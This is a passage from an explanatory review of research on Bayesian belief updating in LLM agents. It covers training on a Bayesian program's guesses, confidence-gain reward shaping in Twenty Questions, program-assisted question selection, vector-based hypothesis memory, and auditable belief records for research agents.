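Sun and colleagues trained models on beliefs, on decisions, or on both. Training on beliefs alone improved them but didn't necessarily improve decisions, while training on decisions alone improved only decisions. Training on both improved both, but only when the test used the same answer format as the training. An agent rewarded only for stopping at the right time may therefore learn to do that and still report the wrong probability.

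### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Further training can nearly eliminate some errors, as BeliefTrack shows for short lists of hypotheses. Another approach is to train a model to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule.

The usual test bed is a simulated travel assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user gives each of these a fixed, hidden weight. Every choice is evidence against the sets of weights that would have favoured a different flight.

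*Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?* reports that Google's Gemma 2 models did poorly on this task and did not improve as they saw more choices. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) reports training models on the recommendations of a Bayesian program. These recommendations are sometimes wrong, because five choices don't fully reveal the user's weights. Even so, Gemma 2 agreed with the program more often after training on them than after training on the right answers. A plausible reason is that the program always makes the same guess from the same evidence, while the right answer varies from user to user,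 so the guesses are a less noisy target. Qiu concludes that the models learned a skill that generalizes to new domains.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* examines what the training changed inside Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on Bayesian guesses chose the same flight as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers and about a third, or chance level, for the original model. Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. The version trained on right answers gave them 48% and 26%.

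Probes of each model's internal activity showed that training on the Bayesian guesses had produced more accurate beliefs about the user's weights. To test how well the models used their beliefs, the researchers fed those beliefs into the Bayesian program's rule for choosing a flight. The version trained on Bayesian guesses was already doing about as well as its beliefs allowed, but the other version could have made better recommendations from the beliefs it had. Transferring the more accurate beliefs into that version improved its recommendations but did not close the gap between the two versions.

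Training on Bayesian guesses therefore improved two steps. But these experiments used the same flight task as the training, with at most five pieces of evidence, so they don't show how such a model would handle fifty failed searches.

### Rewarding progress towards the answer

Imitation requires a program that knows the correct update. Auzina and colleagues avoided this in their method, ΔBelief-RL, by rewarding a model whenever it became more confident in the true answer. If p(t) is the probability the model gives the true answer after turn t, the reward for that turn is

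reward = final result + 0.1 × max(log p(t) − log p(t−1), 0) + penalties,

where the penalties discourage badly formatted, repeated or unnecessary questions.

The "max" removes the penalty for a fall in confidence, so a model whose confidence falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and then recovers is rewarded for the recovery, although it has made no progress. Without the "max", the belief terms would add up to the total change from start to finish, which is zero in this example. In Twenty Questions with truthful answers, a Bayesian's probability for the true answer never falls, so every fall is an error that goes unpenalized. In tasks with misleading evidence, a fall can be correct. Auzina and colleagues ignored falls mainly because large negative rewards made training unstable.

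This training raised a small Qwen3 model's success rate in Twenty Questions from 13% to 34%, while an otherwise similar method that rewarded only the final result reached 24%. The model also beat the one trained only on final results at tasks it had not practised, by 13 percentage points in a game about guessing a city, 11 in simulated customer service and 29 in murder mysteries with five suspects. Although the training games ended after 20 questions, its lead in Twenty Questions grew to 26 points when the limit was 50 questions.

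Most of the improvement from training seems to come from asking better questions rather than from updating beliefs better. Training rewards questions that raise the model's confidence, and both sizes of model learned to repeat themselves less. The larger model (4 billion parameters) also gained confidence in the true answer faster after training. The smaller model did not, but its success rate still rose from 10% to 25%. All of these models played without reasoning.

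Rewarding actual progress also rewards lucky guesses, because guessing a single suspect gains a lot when the guess is right but little on average. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues therefore rewarded the expected gain in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). They calculated it from a fixed list of hypotheses and a larger model's likelihoods, so the trained model's mistaken beliefs could not distort the reward. They found that this worked better than rewarding actual gains. Training on Twenty Questions also carried over to categories the model had not seen and to Medi-Q, a test in which it questions a simulated patient.

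### Taking the calculation out of the model

Another approach leaves the model unchanged but gives part of its work to a program. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury et al., 2025), a procedure for Twenty Questions, uses the model only to propose candidates and questions and to estimate likelihoods. As described earlier, a program filters the candidates and gives the remaining ones equal probabilities. For each question it proposes, the model then estimates the chance of a "yes" for every remaining animal. The program uses these likelihoods to calculate each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest gain.

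The likelihoods don't have to be 0 or 1. A question's expected gain is the uncertainty about its answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if you knew the animal. If a question splits the list cleanly in half, its answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the animal would remove all of it, so the question gains 1 bit. "Is it cute?" might have a 50% chance of a "yes" for every animal. Its answer also has 1 bit of uncertainty, but knowing the animal would remove none of it, so the question gains nothing. A program that assumed the animal always determines the answer would rate the two questions equally.

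This procedure prevents arithmetic errors and stops eliminated animals from returning unless the model misjudges them again. But giving the remaining animals equal probabilities discards weak evidence, since an animal that barely passed the filter counts as much as one that fits perfectly. This matters little in Twenty Questions but more in the payment crash, where most results make a suspect less likely without eliminating it.

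Filbry and colleagues tested whether newer models still need this help by comparing *BED-LLM* with a single prompt. The prompt told the model to list candidates, work out the expected gains and choose a question, all within its own reasoning. It did about as well as *BED-LLM*, and sometimes better, with the two Gemma 4 models and Qwen 3.6. *BED-LLM* had done better in the tests on older models.

The result suggests that reasoning models don't need a program to control every step, at least in this game. The prompt described the method in detail, so the result doesn't show whether they could manage without it. The comparison measured only how often the models found the animal, so it provides little evidence about the probabilities they assigned.

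### Carrying several hypotheses forward

During a long task, the full record may become too long to reread at every step. Many agents replace it with a written summary, which can leave out the evidence or present one explanation as settled too early.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, replaced the summary with a set of vectors, lists of numbers that the model reads directly. One part holds what all the hypotheses have in common, and eight others each represent a possible state of the world, with a weight. After every action, each hypothesis gets a score for how well it predicted the result:

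score = log probability it gave the result − average log probability across the eight.

The scores serve as likelihoods. But a trained network, rather than Bayes' rule, converts them into new hypotheses and weights, so the weights are not guaranteed to be correct posteriors.

Keeping whole hypotheses preserves connections between facts that a list of separate facts would lose. Suppose a mug is in either the cabinet or the sink, with equal probability. A record that stores "cabinet, 50%" and "sink, 50%" as independent facts implies a 25% chance that the mug is in both places and a 25% chance that it is in neither. A record that stores two complete hypotheses with equal weights, one for each place, rules out both of these impossible cases.

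Ding and colleagues built LAMB on Qwen3-8B and trained it on four simulated environments. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, LAMB solved 92.5% of 200 tasks within 30 actions. The same base model solved 62.5% when trained to use the full history, and PABU, a trained system that keeps a written summary, solved 86.5%. PABU spent 20% of its actions repeating failed actions without fixing what had made them fail. LAMB never did this, though it often looked again at things it had already seen.

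The separate hypotheses account for only part of the gain. Without them, success within 50 actions fell from 95.5% to 90.5%, a difference of ten tasks. Training also used the simulator's hidden facts, which a developer wouldn't have for most real tasks.

In one test, the researchers prepared 24 short records in pairs that differed only in whether the agent had seen the object it was looking for. Eight steps later, both the full history and LAMB's vectors still showed, every time, whether the agent had seen it. A model reading PABU's summaries did no better than chance at telling a failed search from a successful one.

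A special memory is not always better than a strong model that reads the full history. Recent general-purpose models were also tested with the full history, without training on the tasks. In ALFWorld, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.5% of tasks, more than LAMB, while Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 78.5% and GPT-5.6-luna solved 65.5%. LAMB did better than all three on a set of science experiments, with 83.5% against 72.5% for Gemini.

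### Records that people can check

Another drawback of LAMB's vectors is that people can't read them. Filbry and colleagues think strict scaffolds may be unnecessary, but they still recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs. The record would let people inspect the agent's conclusions. It would also keep those conclusions consistent across conversations, which models failed to do in separate chats.

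The record should contain the evidence as well as the conclusions. Suppose the agent tracing the payment crash has restored the old library, which didn't stop the crashes, and has found no slow requests in the log. A program can compute the posterior from a table like this one:

| Suspect | Prior | Chance that crashes continue with the old library | Chance of no slow requests in the log | Posterior | Posterior without the library test |
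|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded library | 0.30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Time limit | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Time zone | 0.10 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Full disk | 0.10 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

If the agent later discovers that the old library had failed to install, the program can drop that column and recalculate. The upgraded library then goes from impossible to most likely. If the agent had saved only its latest probabilities, the upgraded library's probability would stay at zero. The table also prevents double counting, because each result appears in it once.

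Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a readable record for agents that do materials research. Each hypothesis has a probability and a permanent log, and the agent can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as refuted only if its probability is 0.2 or below, and as supported only if it is 0.8 or above.

The agent still chooses the new probability itself, so the record doesn't guarantee a correct update, but it does let readers question the update. In one entry, a hypothesis fell from 0.35 to 0.16 after a single result. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.35, and a reader can ask whether the result was really about three times as probable if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. The threshold for refutation is also lenient. If the probabilities are accurate, one in five hypotheses that the agent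 rejects at exactly 0.2 will be true.

In three runs without the record, GPT-5.5 spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on explicitly updating a belief. In three runs with the record, it regularly updated its beliefs after seeing evidence. This shows that the agent used the tools it had, but not that it reached better conclusions. Takahara and Mizoguchi also note that every hypothesis with an initial confidence above 0.7 ended as supported. The agent may have judged these hypotheses well at the start, or it may not have tested them rigorously enough.

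How complete the record is also depends on the model that keeps it. GPT-5.5 settled every hypothesis it proposed, whereas GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its own open on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran its calculations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.
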